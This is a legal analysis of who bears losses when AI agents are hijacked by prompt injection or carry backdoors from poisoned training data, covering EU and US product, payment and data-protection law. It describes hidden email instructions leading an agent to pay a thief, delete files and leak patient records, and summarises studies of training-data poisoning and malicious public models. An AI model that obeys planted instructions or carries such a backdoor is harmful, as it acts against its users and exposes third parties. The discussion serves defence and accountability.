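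Courts have already dealt with a known danger that nobody could remove. In the late 1980s, some British patients caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some donations carried the virus, but for part of that time had no test to identify them. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public expected clean blood. It did not matter that the service could not have avoided the infections.

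The judge also rejected the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, because the danger was well known. This defence protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The PLD keeps it and extends the relevant period for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control. On the judge's reasoning, the defence would be of little use in a claim over prompt injection, which researchers described publicly in 2022. A manufacturer might have a better case if the attack were of an entirely new kind, but it would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that its own engineers had missed it.

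The blood case is an uncertain guide. English judges in two later cases about artificial hips were more willing to consider a product's benefits and whether its risks were avoidable. All these decisions applied a British statute based on the EU's earlier directive, but none of them binds courts in the EU. An email assistant also differs from a blood transfusion because developers now warn openly about prompt injection, while the patients had not been told of the risk.

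Warnings may lower the public's expectations, but only to a point. According to the PLD's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. People may accept that an assistant sometimes summarises an email badly because of something a stranger wrote in it, but they are much less likely to accept that the stranger can delete their photographs.

The family could also argue that the manufacturer failed to supply a security update. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Freshfields explain that this defence generally fails if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a security update that the manufacturer could have supplied. If the manufacturer learned in March how to block an attack and did nothing until June, it could be liable for photographs lost in May. It would not be responsible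 for a user who ignored an available update.

This rule applies only if an update could have stopped the attack. Otherwise, the family would have to show that the assistant was defective for some other reason, such as its unrestricted power to delete files. But an update could also restrict that power, and a court might consider that restriction necessary for safety even if it made the assistant less convenient.

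Manufacturers can prepare for these disputes by recording their decisions about vulnerabilities. Freshfields cite advice from ENISA that a manufacturer may fix a vulnerability, reduce its effects, accept it for a limited time or postpone the fix, but should record its reasons, the person responsible and a date for reviewing the decision. These records would not excuse a defective product under strict liability, but they could help show that the product met the CRA's requirements and was therefore as safe as the law required.

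Under the PLD, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later, so a competitor's safer assistant would not be enough to prove the family's case. The competitor's design could still be evidence of what was possible when the manufacturer sold its assistant.

### A better design

In many American states, a design-defect claim depends largely on whether a safer design was available. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative doesn't have to prevent every accident. Other states use different tests. In California, for example, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

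In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair had struck the driver's head in a head-on collision. General Motors argued that it did not have to design its cars for collisions, because collisions are not an intended use of cars. A federal appeals court disagreed. It held that a manufacturer cannot prevent every crash but knows that crashes will happen, so it must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Similarly, a manufacturer that cannot prevent every hijacking by prompt injection can limit what a hijacked agent does.

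The simplest alternative for the accountancy firm's assistant is to ask the bookkeeper to confirm each request to send invoices to a new address. Suppose one in every 1,000 such requests is forged and would cost somebody €10,000. If each confirmation takes 20 seconds and the bookkeeper's time costs €30 an hour, 1,000 confirmations cost about €170. Even if she approved half the forged requests without looking, the confirmations would prevent an average loss of €5,000 per 1,000 requests. But asking every time is not worthwhile if the assistant is only confirming meetings and a mistake costs €20.

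The impossibility proof does not settle whether an agent is defective, because it counts wrongly refusing and wrongly obeying simply as errors, even though a wrong refusal may waste 20 seconds and wrongly obeying may lose €10,000. A sensible manufacturer would make the assistant cautious when obeying a forged request would be expensive or irreversible, and let it act freely when a mistake would do little harm.

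In October 2025, Meta proposed a more general design rule that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. EchoLeak needed all three. Under the rule, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and searches confidential files could still write summaries for its user, but would need approval to send anything out.

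### The argument from impossibility

Manufacturers have a strong argument that the law should not require agents to be impossible to hijack, because nobody can build one that is. If susceptibility to hijacking were always a defect, careful and careless manufacturers would both be liable for the same attack, and some companies might stop selling useful agents. American law has long recognised that some products are unavoidably unsafe but still worth having. The classic example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. The Restatement (Second) of Torts said that such a product was not defective if the manufacturer prepared it properly and gave adequate warnings.

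The vaccine comparison works for the model's inability to recognise every hostile instruction, but not for everything the product can do. Nobody could remove the vaccine's side effects without losing its benefit, but a manufacturer can usually stop an email assistant from deleting photographs without approval and keep it useful.

A better objection is that limits can take away what the customer is paying for. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), two people injured in a Volkswagen van complained that it protected them less well in a crash than an ordinary car. A federal appeals court ruled for Volkswagen. The van had little space in front of the passengers because it was designed to fit more people or cargo into a short vehicle, and the court would not judge it by the standards of another type of vehicle. The manufacturer of an agent that works overnight could similarly argue that requiring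 a person to approve each step would defeat the agent's purpose. That argument is weaker under the Commission's guidance, which allows for changes to a product's function or purpose if no other measure is adequate.

Approval steps are also imperfect. A bookkeeper who sees 50 requests a day may stop reading them. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes get round approval by exploiting flaws that take effect before the tool asks for it, or by tricking the tool into writing a malicious program that the programmer runs later. Approval does not help when the attack changes what the assistant tells the user, as when a hidden instruction makes it describe a fraudulent invoice as genuine and the user pays it.

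But a manufacturer can set limits that work without anyone's attention. A shop's overnight agent could refund customers up to €50 each and €500 in total, and leave larger refunds until the morning. A backup could keep deleted photographs for 30 days. These limits would make a successful attack much less harmful, even though the agent would be no better at recognising one. A manufacturer that left out such a limit has a weak defence if it argues that prompt injection has no complete fix. If it included reasonable limits and an attacker still caused some damage, the claimant will find it much harder to prove a defect, at least where courts consider whether a risk was avoidable.

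## Who pays when a hijacked agent causes loss

Suppose a dental receptionist buys an AI agent in 2027 for her home laptop. It reads her email, organises her files and pays her bills. It opens a message with hidden instructions and follows them. It sends €4,000 to a thief, deletes her family photographs, and emails the thief a file she had brought home from work that lists 300 patients. Nobody can find the thief.

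Even if her country has put the PLD into national law and she can prove that the agent was defective because it could do all this without asking her, she may not recover everything, because different rules apply to the money, the photographs and the list. The software company may also argue that the thief caused the losses.

### Blaming the thief

Under Article 13 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive (PLD), a manufacturer remains fully liable to an injured person when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the attacker, but the injured person doesn't have to wait for that.

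She must still show that the defect helped cause the damage. If the thief had guessed her password and deleted the photographs himself, the agent's weakness would be irrelevant. A court could also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for example because she had switched off a confirmation step.

If the software company and the model's developer are both liable, the person who suffered the loss can claim the full amount from either. The two companies can then divide the cost between themselves, unless the developer is a small company and the software company agreed in advance not to seek a contribution from it.

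American courts instead ask whether the crime was foreseeable. When Sarah Kline moved into an apartment building in Washington in 1959, it had a doorman day and night. By 1966 the main entrance had no doorman and crime in the building was rising. That year an intruder attacked and robbed her in a hallway. In 1970 a federal appeals court held the landlord liable because the landlord knew about the earlier crimes and was the only one who could secure the hallways.

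Pennsylvania's highest court took a similar view of stolen data in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen the personal and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees from a medical centre and used some of the details to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that the centre had not properly encrypted the data or maintained adequate firewalls. The court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care of it, and that the thieves' crime did not remove that duty.

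Courts are more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable when criminals turn its product into something else. After the World Trade Center was bombed in 1993, its owner sued companies that made the type of fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen that use. Someone who hijacks the receptionist's agent, however, uses the product much as the company sold it, in a way that developers publicly warn about. In an American court, the kind of loss would probably be a bigger obstacle to her claim than the thief's crime.

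### Photographs and money

The PLD covers the photographs because they are private data that a defective product destroyed. If a specialist charges €600 to recover them, the receptionist can claim the €600. If she has a free backup, she may have no financial loss.

The directive leaves compensation for sentimental value to national law. German law mostly limits compensation for non-financial harm to injuries to the person, so she would probably get nothing for the memories. French law is more generous. In 1962 France's highest court allowed compensation for grief over the death of a racehorse called Lunus.

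An American court might also award more than the cost of repair. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug* (1979), a shop had lost a family's home movies after agreeing to splice them together. Washington State's highest court upheld a $7,500 award based on what the films were worth to the family, excluding unusual sentimental value. It also refused to enforce a term on the receipt that limited the claim to the price of new film.

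The PLD treats work data more strictly than work equipment. It excludes property from compensation only if the owner uses it exclusively for work, but its exclusion for data used for professional purposes omits the word "exclusively". If the hijacked agent ruined the laptop, the receptionist could claim for it even though she sometimes works on it. She might not be able to claim for photographs that she also used on the dental practice's website.

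The €4,000 is pure economic loss, which does not by itself give rise to a claim under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (PLD). But she might have a claim if the thief got the money by corrupting her data. Suppose the hidden instructions make the agent replace the account number she has saved for her roofer, and she later pays a €4,000 bill into the thief's account. The agent has corrupted private data, and the PLD covers "all material losses resulting from" that kind of damage, so she could argue that it covers the €4,000. The company would probably reply that legislators meant only the cost of repairing the data. No court has settled the point.

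Unlike the caterer, the receptionist is the software company's customer. The PLD does not affect contract claims, which can cover lost money. A separate EU directive on digital content requires software to have the security that consumers can reasonably expect, and national law determines the damages if it doesn't. In Germany, a company that breaches a contract must generally pay for the resulting loss unless it proves it was not at fault.

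In the United States, the economic loss rule usually prevents a buyer from suing in negligence or product liability over purely financial losses, so she has to rely on the contract, including any liability cap. The rule also protects companies from an unlimited number of claims by people who have no contract with them.

States apply the rule differently. In *Dittman*, the employees could claim purely financial losses because the employer's duty to protect their data did not come from a contract. In the same year, a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected several banks' claim against the grocery chain Schnuck Markets. The banks had replaced cards and reimbursed customers after hackers stole the details of about 2.4 million payment cards. The court would not add a negligence claim to the remedies in the card networks' contracts. A bank that refunded the receptionist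 could face a similar objection if it sued the software company.

### When a payment is authorised in Europe

The receptionist's quickest way to recover the €4,000 is through her bank. Under the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form she had agreed with the bank. If she denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment. A record that the correct codes were used does not necessarily prove that she authorised it.

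Most online transfers also require two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on the customer's phone. The code must be specific to the amount and the recipient, so who pays may depend on what happened on the receptionist's phone.

Suppose the bank's app asked her to approve a €4,000 payment to an unfamiliar name, and she approved it because the agent had described it as a deposit for a new roof. PSD2 would not normally entitle her to a refund, because she consented to the payment, even though she was deceived. If the agent had her password and could read codes sent by text message, it could make the payment without her. She could argue that she had consented to the agent paying her bills, but not to this payment. The bank could reply that they had agreed that entering the correct codes would count as consent.

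Even if the payment was unauthorised, she would lose the refund if the bank proved she had been grossly negligent with her login details. Banks' terms usually forbid customers from sharing these details except with licensed payment services. A court might think it reckless to give them to software that reads strangers' emails, but it might also consider that such behaviour is becoming ordinary. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were already making live purchases for cardholders in Europe.

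She would be better off if the agent used a licensed payment initiation service, which starts payments from a customer's account without the bank's permission. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank would have to refund her first and could then recover the money from the service if the service was responsible.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. The warning may be useless if it reaches only the agent. A thief could also tell the agent to delete the bank's alerts, so that the customer notices the theft late. In August 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the payment company Veracash, that a customer who delays reporting an unauthorised payment can lose the refund even if they report it within the 13-month limit. But when someone has misused a card or login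 details, the customer can lose the refund this way only if the delay was deliberate or grossly negligent.

### What the new Payment Services Regulation would change

The EU is close to replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still had to vote, but the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. The regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If the EU publishes the regulation in January 2027, they will apply from the second half of 2028.

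Linklaters explains that a payment will count as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it, and that the payment provider will be liable. When an agent has been hijacked, who initiated the payment is not obvious. The receptionist could argue that the thief did, by choosing the amount and the account and using her software to send the money. The bank could argue that the agent did, using access she had given it.

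The PSR will also require banks to refund consumers deceived by someone pretending to be their bank. If the hidden message had claimed to come from the receptionist's bank, it would have deceived her agent without her ever seeing it, and a court would have to decide whether the rule extends to deceiving a consumer's software.

She may have a better argument if the bank failed to notice a suspicious payment. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that the PSR links refunds to failures in a bank's transaction monitoring. A €4,000 transfer to a new account in the middle of the night might look suspicious whether a person or an AI agent sent it.

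The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them before each purchase. But Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, notes that the proposal's article on agents does not cover financial services. The article would therefore do little for someone whose agent sends a bank transfer to a thief.

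In July 2026 the UK government asked whether its payment rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. Chargeflow found no response by mid-November. British banks already have to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, usually up to £85,000. A bank could argue that this requirement applies only when the customer, rather than her agent, was deceived. But if the customer knew nothing about the payment, the bank would find it awkward to argue that she had authorised it.

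### Regulation E and the card networks

Suppose instead that the receptionist lived in Ohio and lost $4,000 from her bank account. Regulation E, the main federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, would limit her loss if the transfer was unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) puts the limit at $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and $500 if she reports it within 60 days. The bank has to prove the transfer was authorised. Unlike in Europe, her carelessness does not increase her liability.

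However, she can lose this protection if she gives someone else access to the account. If she gives her brother her card or login details to buy groceries and he buys a television instead, she normally bears the loss until she tells the bank that he may no longer use the account. Lawyers disagree about whether the same rule applies when she gives access to an AI agent.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, treats the question as largely settled in the bank's favour, regardless of whether the customer gave her details to a person or an AI system. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly bear the risk of agents' mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association leaves the question open and specifically asks what happens if an attacker has compromised the agent. Its members would benefit from Goodwin's answer, so its uncertainty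 suggests that the question is not settled.

The exception applies to a "person" the customer gave access to, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The receptionist could argue that software on her laptop is neither, and that she gave no access to the thief, the only other person involved. If ordinary malware had sent the money, the transfer would be unauthorised. The bank could reply that people don't install malware on purpose, whereas she chose to give the agent access. The bank's case would be stronger if the software company ran the agent on its own servers, because she would then have given her details to an organisation.

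A customer would be better protected if a thief tricked her agent into revealing her password and made the transfer himself than if the hijacked agent made it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation E, treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster obtained the account details by deceiving the customer. Deceiving her agent seems similar enough for the same treatment to apply.

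Wire transfers are riskier for the customer. Goodwin explains that, under state law, an unauthorised wire transfer generally still binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The rule also covers business payments, so it would affect a firm whose agent paid a false invoice.

Credit cards are safer in one respect, because a customer normally loses no more than $50 from unauthorised use. However, a charge counts as authorised if the person making it had "apparent authority", and lawyers could dispute whether an agent has it. If the thief posed as a shop and delivered nothing, the customer could instead dispute the charge for non-delivery.

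| How the money leaves | EU now | EU under the PSR | US bank account (Regulation E) | US credit card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays alone, using access she gave it | Disputed; no refund if she authorised it or was grossly negligent | Disputed; she can argue that the fraudster initiated it | Disputed; Goodwin would treat it as authorised | Disputed; depends on the agent's authority |
| The thief gets her details from the agent and pays himself | Refund, unless she was grossly negligent | Refund, unless she was grossly negligent | Probably unauthorised; her loss is limited if she reports it promptly | Probably unauthorised; she loses no more than $50 |
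| She approves the payment because the agent misdescribes it | Normally no refund | Normally no refund, with exceptions such as a fraudster posing as her bank | Normally no refund | No refund for lack of authority, but she can dispute goods that never arrive |

Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for the actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company that lets agents pay with Visa cards. The rules also require the provider to use only the cardholder's criteria. A hijacked payment would break that requirement, but the rules include no separate procedure for disputes about such payments. A card network's rules cannot remove consumers' rights under federal law, so the $50 limit would still apply to unauthorised credit card payments.

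Mastercard's published principles for agent payments do not address liability, according to Chargeflow. Worldpay, a payment processor, considers it largely unresolved how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms split losses, except in straightforward fraud. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may use new payment systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that may lack the card networks' protections.

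One way to prevent disputes is to ask the user to approve every payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, requires a biometric check, such as a face scan, for each one. This should stop many thefts, but not those in which the agent misdescribes the payment to the user.

American regulators have not settled who pays when a hijacked agent causes loss. Chargeflow found no Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guidance on AI agents in November 2026. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was too early for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. No court or regulator appears to have published a decision on a payment by a hijacked agent.

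The receptionist could also sue the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers disputes between users and these companies unresolved, and expects courts to look closely at what the user asked for and what the records show. Its example is an agent that books a flight connection too short for the passenger to clear customs. A hijacking should be easier to judge, because the user didn't ask the agent to pay the thief. But participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, given the legal costs and contract terms that require private arbitration and restrict class actions.

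### The patients' list

The stolen list contains patients' names, addresses and unpaid dental bills. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of its rules. The patients would claim against the dental practice, which is responsible for keeping their data secure.

The practice might blame the thief. In 2019 hackers stole data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and some of those people sued the agency. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. But the organisation must prove that its security was adequate, and it can avoid liability by blaming the hackers only if it shows that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

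The practice is also unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the receptionist. In 2024 the same court held that juris, a German legal database company, could not avoid liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority had failed to follow instructions. The practice would need to show that it had taken real precautions, such as preventing staff from copying patient files to their own laptops. An unenforced ban on AI agents would probably not be enough.

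In the Bulgarian case, the court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Germany's highest civil court went further in November 2024, holding that losing control of personal data is itself damage. That case concerned Facebook users whose details strangers had collected and published, and the court suggested that €100 each might be appropriate. At that rate, the 300 patients could claim €30,000 in total. They might get more, because dental bills are more sensitive than most of the Facebook data, but few people would go to court alone for €100.

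British courts also allow claims for minor harm. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by more than 400 police officers after an administrator posted their pension statements to old addresses. It held that a claim need not meet a minimum level of seriousness, but a fear of misuse must be well founded.

The PLD does not cover the practice's own losses, such as the cost of lawyers, contacting patients and paying compensation. The practice has no contract with the software company to sue under, and many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. It could recover part of the compensation it pays patients under the GDPR if the software company was also legally responsible for handling the data and had breached its duties. But the company may not have known that the list was on the laptop.

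The practice could try to recover the money from the receptionist. German labour courts generally protect employees who were only slightly careless and divide the loss if the carelessness was ordinary. A grossly negligent employee may have to pay all of it. Putting patient records on a laptop with an agent that reads strangers' emails could leave her owing a lot, especially if the practice had told her not to.

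### What remains unpaid

| Loss | Who can claim | From whom and under which rule | What may remain unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | The receptionist | Her bank under payment law; the software company under the contract | All of it, if she authorised the payment and cannot prove a breach of contract |
| Photographs | The receptionist | The software company under the PLD, and the developer if its model was defective | Sentimental value, in countries such as Germany |
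| Patients' distress and financial losses | The patients | The dental practice under the GDPR | Claims without proof of damage, and claims too small to pursue |
| The practice's own costs | The practice | The software company in negligence, where national law allows; the receptionist, within the limits of employment law | Probably most of them |

If the bank refunds the receptionist, it may be left with the loss. It has no contract with the software company. It also cannot recover the €4,000 under the PLD, because the directive lets insurers and others take over an injured person's claim only for losses it covers.

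The caterer, who paid a thief after her accountant's assistant forwarded her invoices, may also have a claim under the GDPR, which, unlike the PLD, does not exclude pure economic loss. The invoices contained her personal data, and the accountancy firm was responsible for protecting them. She would have to show that the thief used the leaked invoices to deceive her, and the firm would have to prove that its security was adequate. That could be difficult for a firm that let an assistant send clients' invoices to strangers without asking anyone. The claim depends on the leak of data about an identifiable person, so a limited company whose invoices contained only the company's details could not make it.

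## Who answers for poisoned training data

The receptionist could show a court the email that hijacked her agent, because it was still in her inbox. If someone had instead poisoned the data used to train the agent's model, the malicious text might have been posted several years earlier on a forum that has since closed. The company that sold her the agent would probably never have seen it.

### How much text an attacker needs

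Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, a lot of text to plant unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and larger models got proportionally more clean text. Counting variations and repeats, the study covered 72 models.

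The researchers tested a harmless backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish when the phrase appeared and otherwise behave normally. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

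This does not show that a stranger could poison a commercial chatbot. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents did not have to get past a developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Implanting more harmful behaviour might take more documents, and many commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

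Two studies from 2026 address some of these doubts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested the filters by simulating an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, without actually posting any. Of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had comment sections. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages into plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. An average page therefore had a 0.13% chance of carrying the poison into the training data (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). An attacker would have to try a few hundred thousand pages to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

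They also trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the models came to favour that company. After further training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern for a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text of three models, trained the models further on clean data, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was ordinary-looking text that could already be on the user's machine. In 92.7% of test cases, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer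 that ran only those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

That is about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than 250 documents contain. But the largest agent still sometimes issued the command when the researchers cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. The two 2026 studies may have different findings on size because clean training often covers well-known companies but hardly ever a secret trigger. If so, a seller who wants chatbots to recommend his car seats has a harder task than a saboteur who uses a secret trigger.

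### Malicious models on public repositories

CMS warn manufacturers that researchers found around 100 models on a large public repository that run malicious code when somebody loads them. The figure comes from *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a 2024 report by the security company JFrog. JFrog adds that most such code came from researchers or bug hunters demonstrating the weakness, for example by making a calculator open on the user's screen. But at least one model gave someone at an outside address control of the computer. JFrog connected a decoy machine to the address used by a similar model, but nobody sent it any commands before the connection ended a day later.

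The latest cases are also few. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). People had downloaded them 2,428 times, though a download does not prove anyone ran the file. Two contained a Windows trojan and three tried to make AI agents fetch and run a script, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models. In the same week, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that steal login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories within the day and that JFrog found no real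 victim.

In these cases somebody had packed hostile code or instructions into a model's files, and the model had learned nothing harmful from its training data. The law can deal with such files fairly easily, because tricking others into running malicious code is an ordinary computer crime and a manufacturer can scan for the code. A learned backdoor, however, is only a pattern in the weights, and Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* says lists of software components and code scans are poorly suited to finding one. Planting one in a model that is free to download can also be cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned such a model in about an hour for less than $100.

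Some reports of poisoning concern something other than training data. Members of a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). But search summaries draw on current web pages, so the incident doesn't show that anyone had corrupted a model's training. No public case appears to show that an outsider's text in training data caused a loss somebody could sue over.

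### Responsibility along the chain

Suppose that in 2026 someone plants text on a programming forum to create a backdoor in models trained on it. A nonprofit copies the forum into a dataset, and a developer trains a model on it. Another company fine-tunes the model to organise files, and a manufacturer builds the fine-tuned model into an agent for home computers. The agent goes on sale in 2028. In 2030 an ordinary folder name triggers the backdoor, and the agent deletes a family's photographs.

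| Who | Duty to prevent the poisoning | Liability to the family |
|---|---|---|
| Person who planted the text | General criminal and civil law | Liable for deliberate harm, if anyone can find them |
| Forum | None towards people who train models; in the EU, it must act on illegal posts it knows about | Very unlikely |
| Dataset compiler | Usually none | Disputed under the PLD; none if the compiler is non-commercial |
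| Developer | AI Act, if the model is among the most capable | Under the PLD, if its model is a defective component |
| Company that fine-tunes | CRA, if it sells a substantially modified product | Under the PLD, as a component maker or as the manufacturer of what it modified |
| Manufacturer | CRA checks on components, from 11 December 2027 | Under the PLD, for the whole product |

The forum is unlikely to be sued. EU law protects website operators from liability for users' posts until they know that a post is illegal, and does not require them to monitor everything users post. American law protects them even more. A moderator also has no reason to suspect an unremarkable technical post that has no effect on human readers.

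Whether the dataset's compiler could be liable depends on whether the dataset counts as a component of the model. The European Union's PLD defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible", and includes raw materials. A claimant could argue that training data is a model's raw material. The compiler could reply that information is not a product, as in the case of the newspaper and the horseradish, and that the finished model does not contain the dataset. The nonprofit in the example would not be liable in either case, because its activity is not commercial. A company that sells datasets would face a greater risk of liability. The CRA's definition is narrower and covers only software and hardware, so a collection of text is probably not a component under it.

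The developer cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale, since the poison was in the model from the start. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor at the time. Under the English judge's reasoning in the hepatitis C case, a developer that knows strangers can poison web text would be liable even for a backdoor it could not find. A court taking a narrower view might ask whether any test then available would have revealed this particular backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' results would help the developer.

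Ordinary negligence law is more favorable to the developer, because the family would have to name a precaution that would have worked. Filtering removes some poisoned data, but Graf and colleagues' simulation suggests that some would still get through.

A company that became a manufacturer by fine-tuning a model would find it hard to argue that a backdoor lay in a part it did not change, because fine-tuning often adjusts weights throughout the model. The company could show that the backdoor existed before fine-tuning, but that would not quite prove that it lay in an unchanged part. The company would have a better defence if it had used a method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small separate set.

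Fine-tuning data also needs checking. Souly and colleagues found that here too, an attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails trains it on text that outsiders wrote.

The manufacturer has the clearest duty. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require it to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties". Sorena, which summarises the Commission's answers to common questions, says that components do not need a CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and that how thoroughly to test a component depends on its role and risk. A poisoned model could pass all the usual checks, which include looking for known vulnerabilities and regular security updates.

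The manufacturer can still exercise due diligence by asking where the training data came from and preferring a developer that keeps records. According to the European Commission's answers, the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover the entire product, so it should consider what the agent could do if the model misbehaved. A backup of deleted files protects the family whether the bad instruction came from an email or from the training data.

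The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. From December 2027, Article 10 will require providers to manage their training data properly, including its origin and cleaning, and to make it as free of errors as possible. Article 15's duty to resist data poisoning begins at the same time. Both duties fall on the provider of the finished system, who may have built it on a model whose training data they cannot see. Neither applies to the family's agent, because organising photographs is not a high-risk use.

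### Proving the link

The family must prove the defect, the loss and the link between them, but a commentary on Mondaq points out that the manufacturer typically knows far more about the product. The PLD addresses this imbalance through disclosure and presumptions.

If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a repair shop's report that the agent deleted the files, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court probably would not make a developer hand over trillions of tokens of training text, but it might order a search for the folder name that triggered the deletion. It can also require the results in an understandable form.

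A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. The manufacturer may have the agent's logs but not the training data, so the family would do better to sue the developer as well. If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the PLD does not require a developer to keep its training data in case somebody sues, and a developer that deleted it years earlier may have nothing to disclose.

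The family may not need the training data. A court must also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, and an agent that deletes photographs when asked to sort them has obviously malfunctioned. The court must then presume that the defect caused the loss if such a defect typically causes that kind of loss. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions, for example with a log showing that a teenager deleted the photographs himself.

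Subtle poisoning is harder to prove. Suppose a child is injured in a car seat that a chatbot recommended because of the invented crash tests. Bad advice is a less obvious malfunction than deleted photographs. The parent could rely on another presumption, for claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case because of technical complexity. She would still have to show that the chatbot was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused the injury, depending on which she could not prove. Finding planted reviews in the training data would help her, but the developer could reply that the chatbot would have recommended the seat anyway because the seat was cheap. She might find it easier to sue the maker of the seat.

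Suppose the developer trained the family's model on two datasets, and experts find planted documents in both. The family doesn't have to say which dataset caused the backdoor, because the agent was defective either way. Which dataset caused it matters when the companies divide the cost. The PLD leaves claims between them to national law, and its presumptions are for people claiming compensation for damage, not for a company trying to recover what it has paid.

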